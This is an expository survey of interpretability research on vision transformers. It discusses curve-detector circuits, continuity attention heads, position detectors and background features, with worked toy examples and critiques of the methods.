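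At layer 2, line detectors combine into L2#579, a curve detector. If the network builds the curve from parts, the features that feed L2#579 should detect lines at different angles. If only one line feature fed it, it would be hard to tell whether L2#579 was a curve built from parts or a slightly bent line that the residual stream carried forward.

At layer 3, curve detectors and line detectors together produce L3#801, which the researchers describe as a more complex curve detector. This last step needs the most caution because L2#579 already detects a curve, so part of L3#801 could be the same detector carried forward by the residual stream. The researchers checked for this in one class circuit by comparing decoder directions, but they don't report the comparison for the curve circuits.

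The stages match those in InceptionV1 closely:

| Stage | InceptionV1 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors, first layer | colour contrast features, layer 0 |
| Line | third layer (conv2d2) | L1#299 |
| Curve | early curve detectors, fourth layer (mixed3a) | L2#579 |
| Later curve | curve neurons, fifth layer (mixed3b), from early curves and lines | L3#801, from curves and lines |

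Even the last row agrees, since both of the later detectors draw on curves and lines together.

The agreement is still weaker evidence than it appears from the table. The researchers knew the InceptionV1 result and named the features by hand, which may have made line and curve detectors easier to recognise where they expected them. Any network that first detects small contrasts and later detects curves will also have something in between, and "line" is a natural name for it. The gradient estimate is the published evidence for the more specific claim that resetting these particular line features would weaken this curve detector.

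### L3#87 in DINOv2 and L3#141 in CLIP

The researchers also traced one curve circuit in each of the other models, for L3#87 in DINOv2 and L3#141 in CLIP. They describe both circuits as combining lines at different angles to form curve detectors, much as in the supervised ViT.

The different angles are a sign that the curve detector is built from several earlier features, because a detector that got its response from only one would not need them.

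DINOv2 has this kind of circuit even though it learned without labels or captions, so curve detectors evidently don't depend on either. All three curve detectors are at layer 3 because the researchers chose to trace features there, so the matching depth is weak evidence of when curve detectors first appear in each model.

Only one feature was traced in each model, so it is unclear how typical these circuits are. The tuning curves cover only the supervised ViT, so there is no comparable evidence that the curve detectors in DINOv2 and CLIP span all angles. Tracing every curve detector in one layer would show whether the line detectors feeding them rotate with the curve, as they do in InceptionV1.

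### The same lines in the wrong places

*Curve Circuits* uses InceptionV1's weights to show where each line must be for a curve detector to respond. The links in the transformer circuits are summed over all tokens, so they show only that lines contribute.

Two invented detectors illustrate the problem. Detector A is the toy curve detector from the InceptionV1 section, before its threshold is applied. It adds 1 for each line that is where it belongs in an upper arc and subtracts 1 for each rising or falling line on the wrong side. Detector B adds 1 for each rising, flat or falling line, wherever it is. Left, middle and right are three neighbouring patches.

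| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper arc | rising | flat | falling | 3 | 3 |
| lower arc | falling | flat | rising | −1 | 3 |
| scrambled lines | flat | rising | falling | 1 | 3 |

Only A detects an upper arc. But tracing both detectors on the upper arc and adding up the links over the patches gives the same circuit for each, with a link of 1 from rising lines, 1 from flat lines and 1 from falling lines. The summed circuit therefore doesn't distinguish a curve detector from a detector for three kinds of line.

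The tuning curves provide some of the missing evidence. An upper arc and a lower arc contain the same lines, so B would respond equally to both, and its tuning curve would have two equal peaks 180° apart. The curve detectors in the second layer of the supervised ViT each respond to a specific angle, so they must be sensitive to something besides which lines are present.

That something could be the arrangement of the lines, or just the position of a flat line. If the researchers drew each arc as half of a circle centred in the patch, the flat part of an upper arc lay near the top of the patch and the flat part of a lower arc lay near the bottom. A detector for a flat line near the top would then respond only to the upper arc, without detecting any curvature. Moving each curve around within its patch would rule this out.

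Summing over tokens loses only the arrangement between patches. Within a patch, the network can represent position with different features, such as one for a horizontal line near the top and another for a horizontal line near the bottom. If L3#801 builds its curve from lines inside a single patch, their arrangement might still be recoverable from which line features feed it. Mapping each feature's response to short lines at different places in the patch would show these differences in position, which the shared label "line detector" hides.

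### Missing negative links

The transformer circuits also lack a counterpart to the negative weights that InceptionV1 uses to reject a curve of the opposite orientation, because a link's score is proportional to how far the earlier feature's activation is from its median. In a picture of an upper arc, a detector for lower arcs is probably at 0. Most features are active on few tokens, so their median is probably also 0. The score is then 0, no matter how strongly the lower-arc detector would inhibit L3#801 if it were active.

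Tracing the circuit on a lower arc instead doesn't directly help. TopK then sets L3#801 to zero, and small changes in the earlier features leave it there, so every gradient is zero. Researchers could instead explain the feature's score before TopK. They could also use a picture of an upper arc with a faint lower arc on top, so that both detectors are active at once.

It is therefore unknown whether L3#801 rejects opposite curves by inhibition, as InceptionV1's neurons do, or by simply requiring more positive evidence.

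### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test is to rearrange the same lines. One could draw an arc as a row of short, separate dashes, then move the dashes without changing their angles. Since the dashes don't touch in either picture, moving them creates no new corners or breaks. If L3#801 responds strongly to the arc and weakly to the moved dashes, its response depends on how the dashes are arranged.

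A vision transformer allows an unusually clean version of this test for a curve that crosses several patches. The patch embedding processes each patch alone, so it never processes the borders between patches, and swapping two whole patches leaves the content of each unchanged. In a convolutional network, the swap would create false edges where the patches meet, and filters that overlap the border would respond to them.

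Researchers could find a patch where L3#801 is strongly active and swap the patches around it. The detector's activation would fall if it depends on those neighbours, but hardly change if it works mainly within the one patch. Swapping the same number of patches that contain no lines would be a control, because any swap may disturb attention.

An analysis could also record the links' positions with little computation. A curve detector's activation at one patch is a single number, so one backward pass gives its slope with respect to every layer-2 feature at every token. Averaging these slopes over many photographs and arranging them by distance and direction from the curve's patch would produce a map much like InceptionV1's 5 by 5 sets of weights. If the network builds upper curves in the same way, rising lines should have positive slopes to the left of the curve's top and negative slopes to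 the right.

Such a map would still be an estimate from gradients, with the attention weights held constant. As a final check, one could change one line feature at one patch and rerun the network, then do the same at a patch on the other side of the curve. Adding a rising line on the right, where it doesn't belong, should lower the activation of L3#801. If it doesn't, the network may detect upper curves differently from InceptionV1, even though both have line features in the preceding stage.

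## How attention heads follow a curve from patch to patch

When a curve spans more than one patch, some attention head has to combine its pieces, preferably without mixing in lines from nearby objects. The summed links in the circuit for L3#801 don't show whether any head does this.

People tend to group pieces that continue smoothly into one another, a tendency psychologists call continuity. People also group things that are close together or look alike. To find out whether a transformer uses continuity, researchers first need to measure whether it groups two patches at all.

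### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Their best probe computes

p(x, y) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two patches' tokens, W and b are learned, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other. To see why this helps, suppose a picture contains two objects, and one number in each token is +1 if the patch is on the first object and −1 if it is on the second.

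| Pair of patches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| both on the first object | 2 | 1 |
| both on the second object | −2 | 1 |
| one on each | 0 | −1 |

A probe that only adds the two tokens can't separate the mixed pair from the other two, because the mixed pair's sum lies between theirs. The product of the two tokens separates them easily. Attention scores are also built from products of two tokens' numbers, so an attention head could use the same information to decide where to attend.

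Li and colleagues tested the probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. A probe that always answered "different objects" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the actual probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% |

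MAE (masked autoencoder) is a ViT trained to reconstruct the hidden parts of a picture. Its poor result suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce this kind of grouping.

In DINOv2-Large, the grouping changes with depth. Li and colleagues made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped similar surfaces, middle layers increasingly separated the individual objects, and late layers grouped all the red cars together.

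Some evidence suggests that the network uses this information. In two examples from the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights, but only at 0.16 and 0.20. Li and colleagues also took the part of each token that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches, which lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2. But shuffling any large part of the tokens might lower the score by a similar amount, and they don't report a comparison with an unrelated part.

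A single accuracy figure also says little about which patches the network groups. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output for two patches of the same object depends on the distance d between them, and fitted

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The length λ was about 5.5 patches in DINOv3 and 7.6 in CLIP. MAE again had almost no signal to measure.

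Singal notes that some decline is expected, since nearby patches tend to look alike. Singal interprets the constant c, about 0.43 in DINOv3, as a remaining signal that tracks the object's class. But the curve includes only pairs from the same object, and c would carry no information about objects if the probe gave equally distant pairs from different objects the same probability.

In photographs, then, the probe can benefit from closeness, similar appearance and shared class. Isolating continuity takes pictures in which these cues help less.

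### Two identical blobs

In *I Walk the Line*, a 2026 paper for *How Do Vision Models Work?*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, Tartaglini and Lepori drew such pictures. One set shows two copies of a filled blob on a plain background. Another shows two copies of an open curve, drawn 6 pixels thick. The copies have the same colour and shape, so appearance is little help in telling them apart. They are also only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so a patch on one blob can be closer to the other blob than to the far side of its own.

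Tartaglini and Lepori made two scrambled versions of these pictures. In one, they rotated each patch containing part of an object by 90°, 180° or 270°. In the other, they left the patches upright but shuffled them among the positions the objects occupied. Both versions keep the patches' contents and break the contours between them.

They tested seven Base-size ViTs, including the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. The table gives the probes' highest accuracy across layers. For the scrambled pictures, it gives the better result of the two versions, which makes the drop look smaller.

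| Model | Blobs | Scrambled blobs | Curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

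Breaking the contours lowers every model's accuracy, by 6 to 12 percentage points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves. The larger drop for curves makes sense because a thin stroke has no filled interior to help the probe.

Continuity is only one of several cues. On the scrambled pictures, the probes still reach 75% to 87% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 50.1%. In every model, they keep more than 60% of their accuracy above the baseline. Closeness probably explains much of this, since scrambling doesn't change which positions are occupied.

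MAE did best on blobs but worst on photographs. The two studies used different sizes of MAE, but size is unlikely to explain such a reversal. More plausibly, following an outline and recognising an object are different abilities. To fill in a hidden patch, a network has to continue the lines that run into it, which it can often do without recognising the object.

### Finding the heads

A probe shows that the tokens contain grouping information, but it doesn't show how that information got there. Tartaglini and Lepori therefore looked for attention heads that attend more to a neighbouring patch when a contour continues into it. They call these continuity heads.

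They took a patch on the boundary of a shape and slid it past its neighbours, measuring how much attention it received from them at each step. They then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated, so that it had the same pixels but no longer continued the contour. The continuity index at a displacement of t pixels is

S(t) = attention to the patch / attention to the rotated patch

An index of 8 at t = 0, where the patch lines up with its neighbours, means the head gives the patch eight times as much attention when the patch completes the contour. An index of 1 means continuity makes no difference.

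The softmax makes attention weights proportional to the exponential of the score, q · k / √64. If the patch receives only a small share of the total attention, an index of 8 means that completing the contour raises its score by ln 8, or about 2.1. Since √64 = 8, the dot product q · k rises by about 8 × 2.1 ≈ 17.

A head could follow a curve by using the query to represent where a line leaves one patch and the key to represent where a line enters another, with a high score when the two match. It would also have to use the position embeddings to identify which patches are next to each other. Nobody has yet shown that continuity heads work this way.

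The heads with the highest indices respond most strongly near t = 0 and less as the patch slides out of line, while those with the lowest indices lack this pattern. Rotating the patch isn't enough to show that a head responds to continuity. Neighbouring pieces of a smooth contour have similar angles, so a head that attends to patches with lines at a similar angle would also respond less when the patch turns by 90°. Sliding the patch keeps the angle but breaks the alignment. The overall scores for all heads use only t = 0, so some heads with moderately high scores may respond to similar angles rather than continuity.

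Head 10 in layer 1 of CLIP ViT-B/16 is one example of a continuity head. Most of the strongest ones lie in the first four layers, but their depth varies by model:

| Model | Where continuity heads are concentrated |
|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 and B/32 | layers 1 and 2 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | most in layer 2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | before layer 4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | some in later layers |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, MAE ViT-B/16 | up to layers 4 and 5 |

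The probe's accuracy rises or peaks at roughly the same depths. In untrained networks with the same architecture, the index is 1 in every layer except layer 0, where the tokens still closely reflect the pixels. The later heads must therefore have learned their preference during training.

To check that these heads aren't specific to blobs, Tartaglini and Lepori also calculated the index at t = 0 for drawn curves and for the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. For the photographs they used a stricter control, choosing whichever quarter turn drew more attention. The correlation between the scores of a model's 144 heads on two sets of pictures averaged 0.664. The published p-values imply that individual Pearson correlations ranged from about 0.29 to 0.86, so in some models a head's score on one set only roughly predicts its score on another. Still, many of the heads that follow artificial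 contours evidently follow natural ones too.

Because the index is a ratio, it can overstate a head's importance in a circuit. A head that raises its attention from 0.0001 to 0.0008 scores the same as one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.8, although the first head moves almost no information between the patches.

### Removing the heads

If continuity heads join the pieces of a contour, removing them should make it harder to tell which patches belong together. For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori chose the five heads with the highest scores up to that point in the network. They replaced each head's output with its average, so it no longer depended on the picture, and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell.

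They did the same with scrambled pictures, since removing heads can also damage grouping by closeness. Their measure is

selectivity = drop on whole shapes − drop on scrambled shapes

If accuracy falls by 10 points on whole blobs and by 4 points on scrambled ones, the selectivity is 6 points. For comparison, the researchers removed 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the continuity set.

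Removing the continuity heads typically did more selective damage than removing random heads, but only in some layers (at least one per model). In other layers, removing random heads did as much selective damage or more. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but somewhat preliminary. They point out that many models have far more than five plausible continuity heads, so some of the random sets probably included a few, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

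The choice of layer could also make the difference look larger, because with 12 layers to choose from, even an ordinary set of heads may do well in one. If a set has a 25% chance of landing in the top quarter of random sets in any one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. The true figure is lower because the layers aren't independent: removing a head in an early layer affects all later layers. But success in one layer per model is still a weak standard. Choosing the layer on one set of pictures and testing it on another would be more convincing.

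Probe accuracy can also fall further on whole shapes than on scrambled ones. In the supervised ViT-B/16, accuracy on blobs is 45.4 points above the baseline for whole shapes and 34.6 for scrambled ones. Damage that removed a fifth of each margin would lower accuracy by 9.1 and 6.9 points, giving a selectivity of 2.2 without any specific effect on continuity. Random heads are a fair comparison only if removing them does about as much overall damage as removing the heads being tested.

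The evidence that continuity heads exist is stronger than the evidence that the network depends on them to group patches. Their attention changes as expected when a contour breaks, and the same heads tend to respond in both drawings and photographs. The removal experiment makes it likely that they contribute to grouping, but other heads may do much of the same grouping.

### Connecting the heads to a curve detector

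The heads provide a plausible mechanism for joining pieces of a curve, but no experiment has connected them to a particular curve feature. A network could encode that five patches lie on one contour without representing the contour's shape, for example without any feature that distinguishes an upper arc from a lower one. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between information about features, such as that something is blue and something is a circle, and information about which features belong together, such as that the circle is blue.

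In the supervised models, continuity heads are concentrated in layers 1 and 2, just before L3#801 appears, so they are early enough to contribute to it. However, L3#801 may respond mainly to small curves within single patches, in which case it wouldn't need these heads.

Removing the continuity heads and measuring L3#801 directly would help settle this. If the heads supply L3#801's line segments, its activation should fall for a large arc that crosses several patches, but much less for a tight curve that fits inside one. One could also keep the heads and block only what they carry from neighbouring patches on the arc to the patch where L3#801 is active. Doing the same for an equal number of patches off the arc would show how much of the drop is specific to the curve.

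## Position detectors

An attention head can follow a curve into the next patch only if the tokens encode each patch's position. Attention doesn't provide this information, so a vision transformer adds it to the tokens at the start. As a result, some features respond to a particular place in the image, whatever appears there.

### Why patches need position embeddings

Neither attention nor the MLPs depend on the order of the tokens. If we removed the position embeddings from a network and shuffled the 196 patches of a photograph, each patch's token would end up with the same vector as before, at a different place in the sequence, and the class token wouldn't change. The network would therefore give the same class scores to a photograph of a face and to a copy with its patches shuffled.

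Position embeddings prevent this. The token for patch p starts as x_p + γ_p, its patch embedding plus its position embedding. Because γ_p is the same in every image, a feature can respond to it alone. Ignoring normalisation, a feature with encoder direction w has the score

w · (x_p + γ_p − b) = w · x_p + w · γ_p − w · b

Suppose w · b is 0, w · x_p stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and w · γ_p is 4 in the top row and 0 elsewhere. The score is then at least 3.5 in the top row and at most 0.5 elsewhere, so the feature detects the top row regardless of the picture.

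### A test for position detectors

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds such features automatically, using a test that Voita and colleagues had applied to language models. The test computes the mutual information between a patch's position and whether the feature is active there, which measures how much the position helps to predict the activity:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

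T is the number of patches, f_p is how often the feature is active at patch p, and f is its average rate over all patches.

For example, take an image with four positions and a feature that is active 90% of the time at the first and 10% of the time at each of the others. Its overall rate is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. With natural logarithms, the terms in the sum are:

| Position | Rate | Term |
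|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.794 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.116 each |

The average of the four terms is about 0.29. A feature that is active 30% of the time at every position has the same overall rate but scores 0, because every logarithm is ln 1.

The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, because the position detectors' scores were clearly separate from those of other features.

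A detector's highest possible score depends on how much of the image it covers. The next table gives the scores on a 14 by 14 grid for ideal detectors, which are always active inside their own area and never outside it.

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| one patch | 0.032 |
| two patches | 0.057 |
| one row | 0.257 |
| left half of the image | 0.693 |

A perfect detector for a single patch fails the test, even with base-2 logarithms, which raise its score only to 0.046. Any single-patch detector that passed must therefore have been active at other patches too, at least occasionally, and the test may have missed the sharpest detectors. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure but divides it by the entropy, which measures how much there is to predict. With that correction, all four detectors in the table would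 score 1.

The test can also mistake an object detector for a position detector because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the sky tends to be at the top of photographs, the ground at the bottom and people near the centre. A sky detector active on 30% of the patches in the top half and 2% in the bottom half would score 0.085 and pass.

### How the detectors cover the image

To see what each position detector responds to, the researchers mapped its average activation at every patch. In the early layers, the maps tend to show a single row, column or patch. Few things in photographs always appear in the same column, so these features almost certainly respond to the position embeddings. The maps are more diffuse in deeper layers, and the researchers think this is probably because attention mixes positional information between tokens. A sky detector would also produce a diffuse patch of activity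 near the top, so the evidence that these later features detect position is weaker.

Together, the position detectors cover every patch. Fourteen row detectors and 14 column detectors are enough to identify each of the 196 patches. But coverage doesn't show how precisely the network represents position. One detector for the left half of the image and another for the right half would also cover every patch, while distinguishing only two places.

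### The circuit for L3#509

In the supervised ViT, feature L3#509 responds to the left side of an object. Its circuit starts with two sharp position detectors at layer 0, L0#80 and L0#169, which combine into a broader one at layer 1, L1#239. This position information contributes to L3#509 along with other nodes, including L2#E, the error term at layer 2.

Broad position detectors could form by adding sharp ones together. If L0#80 covered one column and L0#169 the next, a feature that added them would cover both. The broadening could also be a side effect of attention. A token that attends to its neighbours picks up some of their position vectors, which blurs its own position whether or not a broader detector is useful in later layers.

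The importance of L2#E means the named features don't fully explain L3#509. The circuit gives an estimate of how much the error term contributes, but doesn't show what it contains. The layer-2 dictionary may have missed a feature, such as one for a boundary with an object on its right, or it may have found all the relevant features but got their strengths slightly wrong. A larger dictionary could help distinguish these cases. If a feature was missing, it should appear as a new entry and take over much of the error term's link to L3#509.

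The gap matters because the features named at layers 0 and 1 encode position in the image, while L3#509 encodes position on an object. Information about the object must enter somewhere in between, but the published description includes no feature that supplies it.

The position detectors' links depend on how the researchers calculated the medians used as neutral values. If they took a separate median for each patch, a detector that was equally active at a given patch in every image would always score 0 there. These detectors did enter the circuit, so either the median pools all the patches or the detectors' activations vary between images. If it pools them, resetting a detector to the median removes position information that is present in every real image, and the network may respond unusually.

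### Left of the image or left of the object

A detector for the left of the image stays where it is when an object moves, while a detector for the left of an object has to move with it. In photographs, the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a row has eight patches, and an object covers four of them:

| Columns the object covers | Left half of the image | Object present and in the left half of the image | Left half of the object |
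|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | none | 5–6 |

A feature that combines "an object is here" with "this is the left half of the image" correctly detects the left side of a centred object, but fails once the object moves to the right. Photographers usually put their subject near the centre, so the examples that activate L3#509 most strongly may not show whether it detects the left side of objects wherever they are or uses this shortcut.

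To detect the left side of an object anywhere, the network has to compare a patch's position with the object's. An attention head and an MLP could do this together. At each patch of the object, the head could attend equally to all the object's patches and copy their column numbers, which would give the object's average column, m. The MLP could then subtract the patch's own column, c:

output = max(0, m − c)

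If the object covers columns 3 to 6, m is 4.5 and the outputs at its four patches are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. If it covers columns 5 to 8, m is 6.5 and the outputs are the same. The detector therefore responds to position within the object, even though all its position information comes from detectors for places in the image. Such a head would have to pick out the patches of one object. The probes of Li, Salehi and colleagues suggest that tokens contain some information about which patches belong to the same object.

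A simpler method would work only at the object's edge. A head that always attended to the patch immediately to the left could indicate whether that patch was background, and the MLP could combine this with whether the current patch contained an object. When the boundary runs through the current patch, that patch's pixels alone might be enough.

Since the circuit's links skip over attention and the MLPs, they don't show which of these methods L3#509 uses. Sliding an object across a plain background would show whether it uses the shortcut. Another test would be to mirror the position embeddings from left to right without changing the pixels. If L3#509 relies on the embeddings to locate the object's left side, it should now respond on the right. If it detects a left boundary from the pixels in a single patch, it should still respond on the left.

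### Separating position from content

In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine whether an attention head matches two tokens because of their position, their content, or both. They compared a supervised ViT-B/16 with a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 that has registers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

Their first step is to split each token into three parts. The overall part is the average over all images and positions. The position part is the average at one position over all images, minus the overall part. The content part is whatever remains. The table shows this for one number in the tokens, with two images and two positions:

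| Token | Value | Overall | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image A, left | 5 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| image A, right | 1 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| image B, left | 7 | 4 | +2 | +1 |
| image B, right | 3 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

The position part has the same weakness as the mutual information test. If the sky is usually at the top of the photographs, it contributes to the average token there, and the method counts that contribution as position.

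Doshi and colleagues checked the split by training linear probes to predict a patch's position from its content part. The probes did no better than chance, but this was nearly guaranteed because the split gives the content parts the same average at every position, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. A nonlinear probe would be a harder test.

The second step is to split each attention head into separate channels, called modes. Before scaling, the attention score between tokens a_i and a_j is a_i W a_jᵀ, where W is the product of the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites this score as a sum over 64 modes:

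score(i, j) = Σ_m σ_m (a_i · u_m)(a_j · v_m)

Each mode pairs a direction u_m in the token that attends with a direction v_m in the token that receives attention, and has strength σ_m. Pan, Philip and colleagues had already split W this way in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024). They found that tokens in the early layers of many vision transformers attend more to similar tokens, especially in models trained to classify images. Two tokens can be similar in position or content, but the paper's analysis didn't need to separate these kinds of similarity.

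The third step is to substitute the three parts for each token and measure the "energy" of every combination, which is the square of its contribution to the score. Suppose a mode has strength 1, the overall parts are zero, and the other parts have the following sizes along the mode's two directions:

| Attending token | Token receiving attention | Contribution | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| position, 2 | position, 1 | 2 | 4 |
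| position, 2 | content, 3 | 6 | 36 |
| content, 1 | position, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| content, 1 | content, 3 | 3 | 9 |

This mode mainly matches the position of one patch with the content of another. Each side has three parts, which gives nine combinations, or six after merging mirrored pairs. The content–position energy is 18.5, the average of the two mixed rows.

### Three types of head

According to Doshi and colleagues, the heads in both models fall into three types. Content–content heads match one kind of thing with another. In DINOv2, for example, one mode links ears to snouts and another links eyes to heads. Position–position heads match places, such as the top of the image with the bottom. Content–position heads match places with things, such as the left of the image with faces or the centre with hands. The modes within a head also specialise, slightly more in DINOv2.

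The separation between types may be less sharp than it appears. The paper's appendix describes dividing each energy by the head's total for that combination before comparing position with content. Suppose a head has two modes with content energies of 90 and 60 and position energies of 1 and 4. The second mode has 40% of the head's content energy and 80% of its position energy, so it would look like a position mode, although its content energy is 15 times its position energy. If the plots of specialisation use these shares, they show how each mode compares with the others in its head, but not whether its own energy is mostly position or content.

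Content–content interactions have the most energy in both models, followed by content–position interactions. Doshi and colleagues also report that content–position interactions account for a larger share of the energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised ViT in every layer. They show this in a chart without giving percentages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. They compare only one model of each kind, so the difference could come from self-supervision, the training images or the registers.

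Energy is also an imperfect measure of how a head uses position. When the token receiving attention contributes only its overall part, the product is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it, but the method still counts it as energy. The method also leaves out the value vectors, which carry the information that a head moves. The head in the earlier example, which finds an object's average column, selects patches by their content and copies their positions. The method would count it as a content–content head, even though it computes the object's position.

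### How long position information lasts

Doshi and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a patch's exact position from its complete token. The probes were almost perfect in the early layers of both models. In the middle layers, accuracy fell faster in the supervised ViT than in DINOv2, and by the deepest layers it was about 20% in both. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time in the supervised ViT and 0.4% in DINOv2, so the deepest layers still contain a good deal of position information.

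The models differ more in the form of this information than in their final accuracy. Doshi and colleagues plotted the position parts of all patches along the three directions in which those parts vary most. In DINOv2, the patches form a roughly flat sheet in every layer, and patches that are neighbours in the image stay next to each other. In the supervised ViT, the sheet collapses towards a single line by layer 5. L3#509 comes before the collapse, when rows and columns are still easy to tell apart.

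The collapse also weakens the residual replacement study's evidence that the supervised ViT represents position completely throughout the network. The study takes the position detectors' complete coverage as a sign of this, but detectors arranged along a single line, for example by distance from the centre, could cover every patch without distinguishing left from right. The probes' 20% accuracy suggests that some finer positional information survives in directions the plot leaves out.

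In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used images with no natural top or bottom, so that content such as sky could not reveal a patch's position. These were microscope images of uniform materials, textures and random noise. Linear probes on the final tokens of a small DINOv2 model predicted a patch's horizontal or vertical position with an R² of at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Some individual values in the tokens rose steadily across the image whatever it showed. The researchers found much less positional information in CLIP and in supervised models, which supports the claim that DINOv2 preserves position better.

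Yu and colleagues found a similar difference in the attention keys. They clustered the keys from many photographs and measured how well a patch's position predicted its key's cluster. Position was a strong predictor in DINOv2 and a much weaker one in the original DINO, which is also self-supervised. It was also a strong predictor in MAE and other models trained to fill in hidden patches. Position is useful for that task because a hidden patch has no content of its own, so the network must infer what belongs there. The Base-size DINOv2 was not trained with hidden patches, but it could have inherited the effect from its larger teacher.

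Although DINOv2 preserves absolute position, it seems to need little more than the distance between patches to label the parts of ordinary photographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues removed the position embeddings from the small DINOv2 model and instead lowered each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two patches. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so that no patch was nearer to a border than any other. After they retrained the model to reproduce the original's outputs, its tokens contained much less information about absolute position. Its labelling accuracy stayed about the same, and improved on some tests.

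## Background detectors

A patch of grass is background in a photograph of a dog but part of the subject in a photograph of a lawn. The patch may have the same pixels and position in both images, so a background detector also needs information about the main object, usually from other patches.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, annotators counted a feature as background if it captured the entire area outside the main object. The paper traces circuits for two such features, L4#1203 in DINOv2 and L4#70 in CLIP. Both only partly fit the definition, because L4#1203 responds to background at the top and bottom of the image and L4#70 only to background at the bottom.

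### Background at the top and bottom in DINOv2

L4#1203 receives input from several detectors for vertical position, along with other features. As with L3#509, position alone could explain much of L4#1203's behaviour if the main object is usually near the centre. A feature that adds up detectors for the top four and bottom four of DINOv2's 16 rows would then usually mark background correctly, but it would also respond to the legs of a dog standing in rows 9 to 16.

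If L4#1203 worked only in this way, it would be active at the same places in every image and would belong in the researchers' positional category. The name they chose suggests that its activity changes with the image, presumably because of the other features that feed into it. They don't identify those features, so it is unclear whether the circuit contains any information about the object.

### Background at the bottom in CLIP

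In the circuit for L4#70, a colour detector at layer 2 (L2#84) influences an object detector, L3#419. L3#419 combines with L3#1515, a detector for the bottom of the image.

The researchers report only that the two features combine. They don't give the sign of either link, and their diagrams shade links by importance. One would still expect the object detector to lower the background feature, since a patch that contains the object isn't background.

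Two invented detectors show why the sign matters. In a column of four patches, the object covers patches 2 and 3, and patches 3 and 4 count as the bottom. At each patch, "bottom" and "object" are either 1 or 0. The number e is 1 if an object appears anywhere in the column.

subtracting detector = max(0, bottom − 2 × object)

conditional detector = max(0, bottom + e − 2 × object − 1)

| Patch | Bottom | Object | Subtracting | Conditional |
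|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both detectors find the background at the bottom. If the object disappears, the subtracting detector responds at patches 3 and 4, while the conditional detector doesn't respond anywhere. The object feature can only lower the subtracting detector's output, but it lowers the conditional detector's output at its own patch and raises it at other patches. An attention head would have to carry e to those other patches.

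The gradient method would probably miss the subtraction, just as it would miss a lower-arc detector that inhibits L3#801. So the object feature would have no link to the subtracting detector but a positive link to the conditional one.

The circuit for L4#70 includes L3#419. The published selection formula sums signed scores, so a feature with a strongly negative link would rank last. If the researchers applied the formula as written, L3#419 probably increases L4#70's activation.

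It could do so in two ways. L4#70 may be a conditional detector that responds at the bottom of the image when there is an object elsewhere. Or L3#419 may detect background, which is possible because the researchers' object category includes the ground and the sky. For example, a grass detector, fed by a green detector, would raise a feature for "ground at the bottom" without comparing an object with its surroundings.

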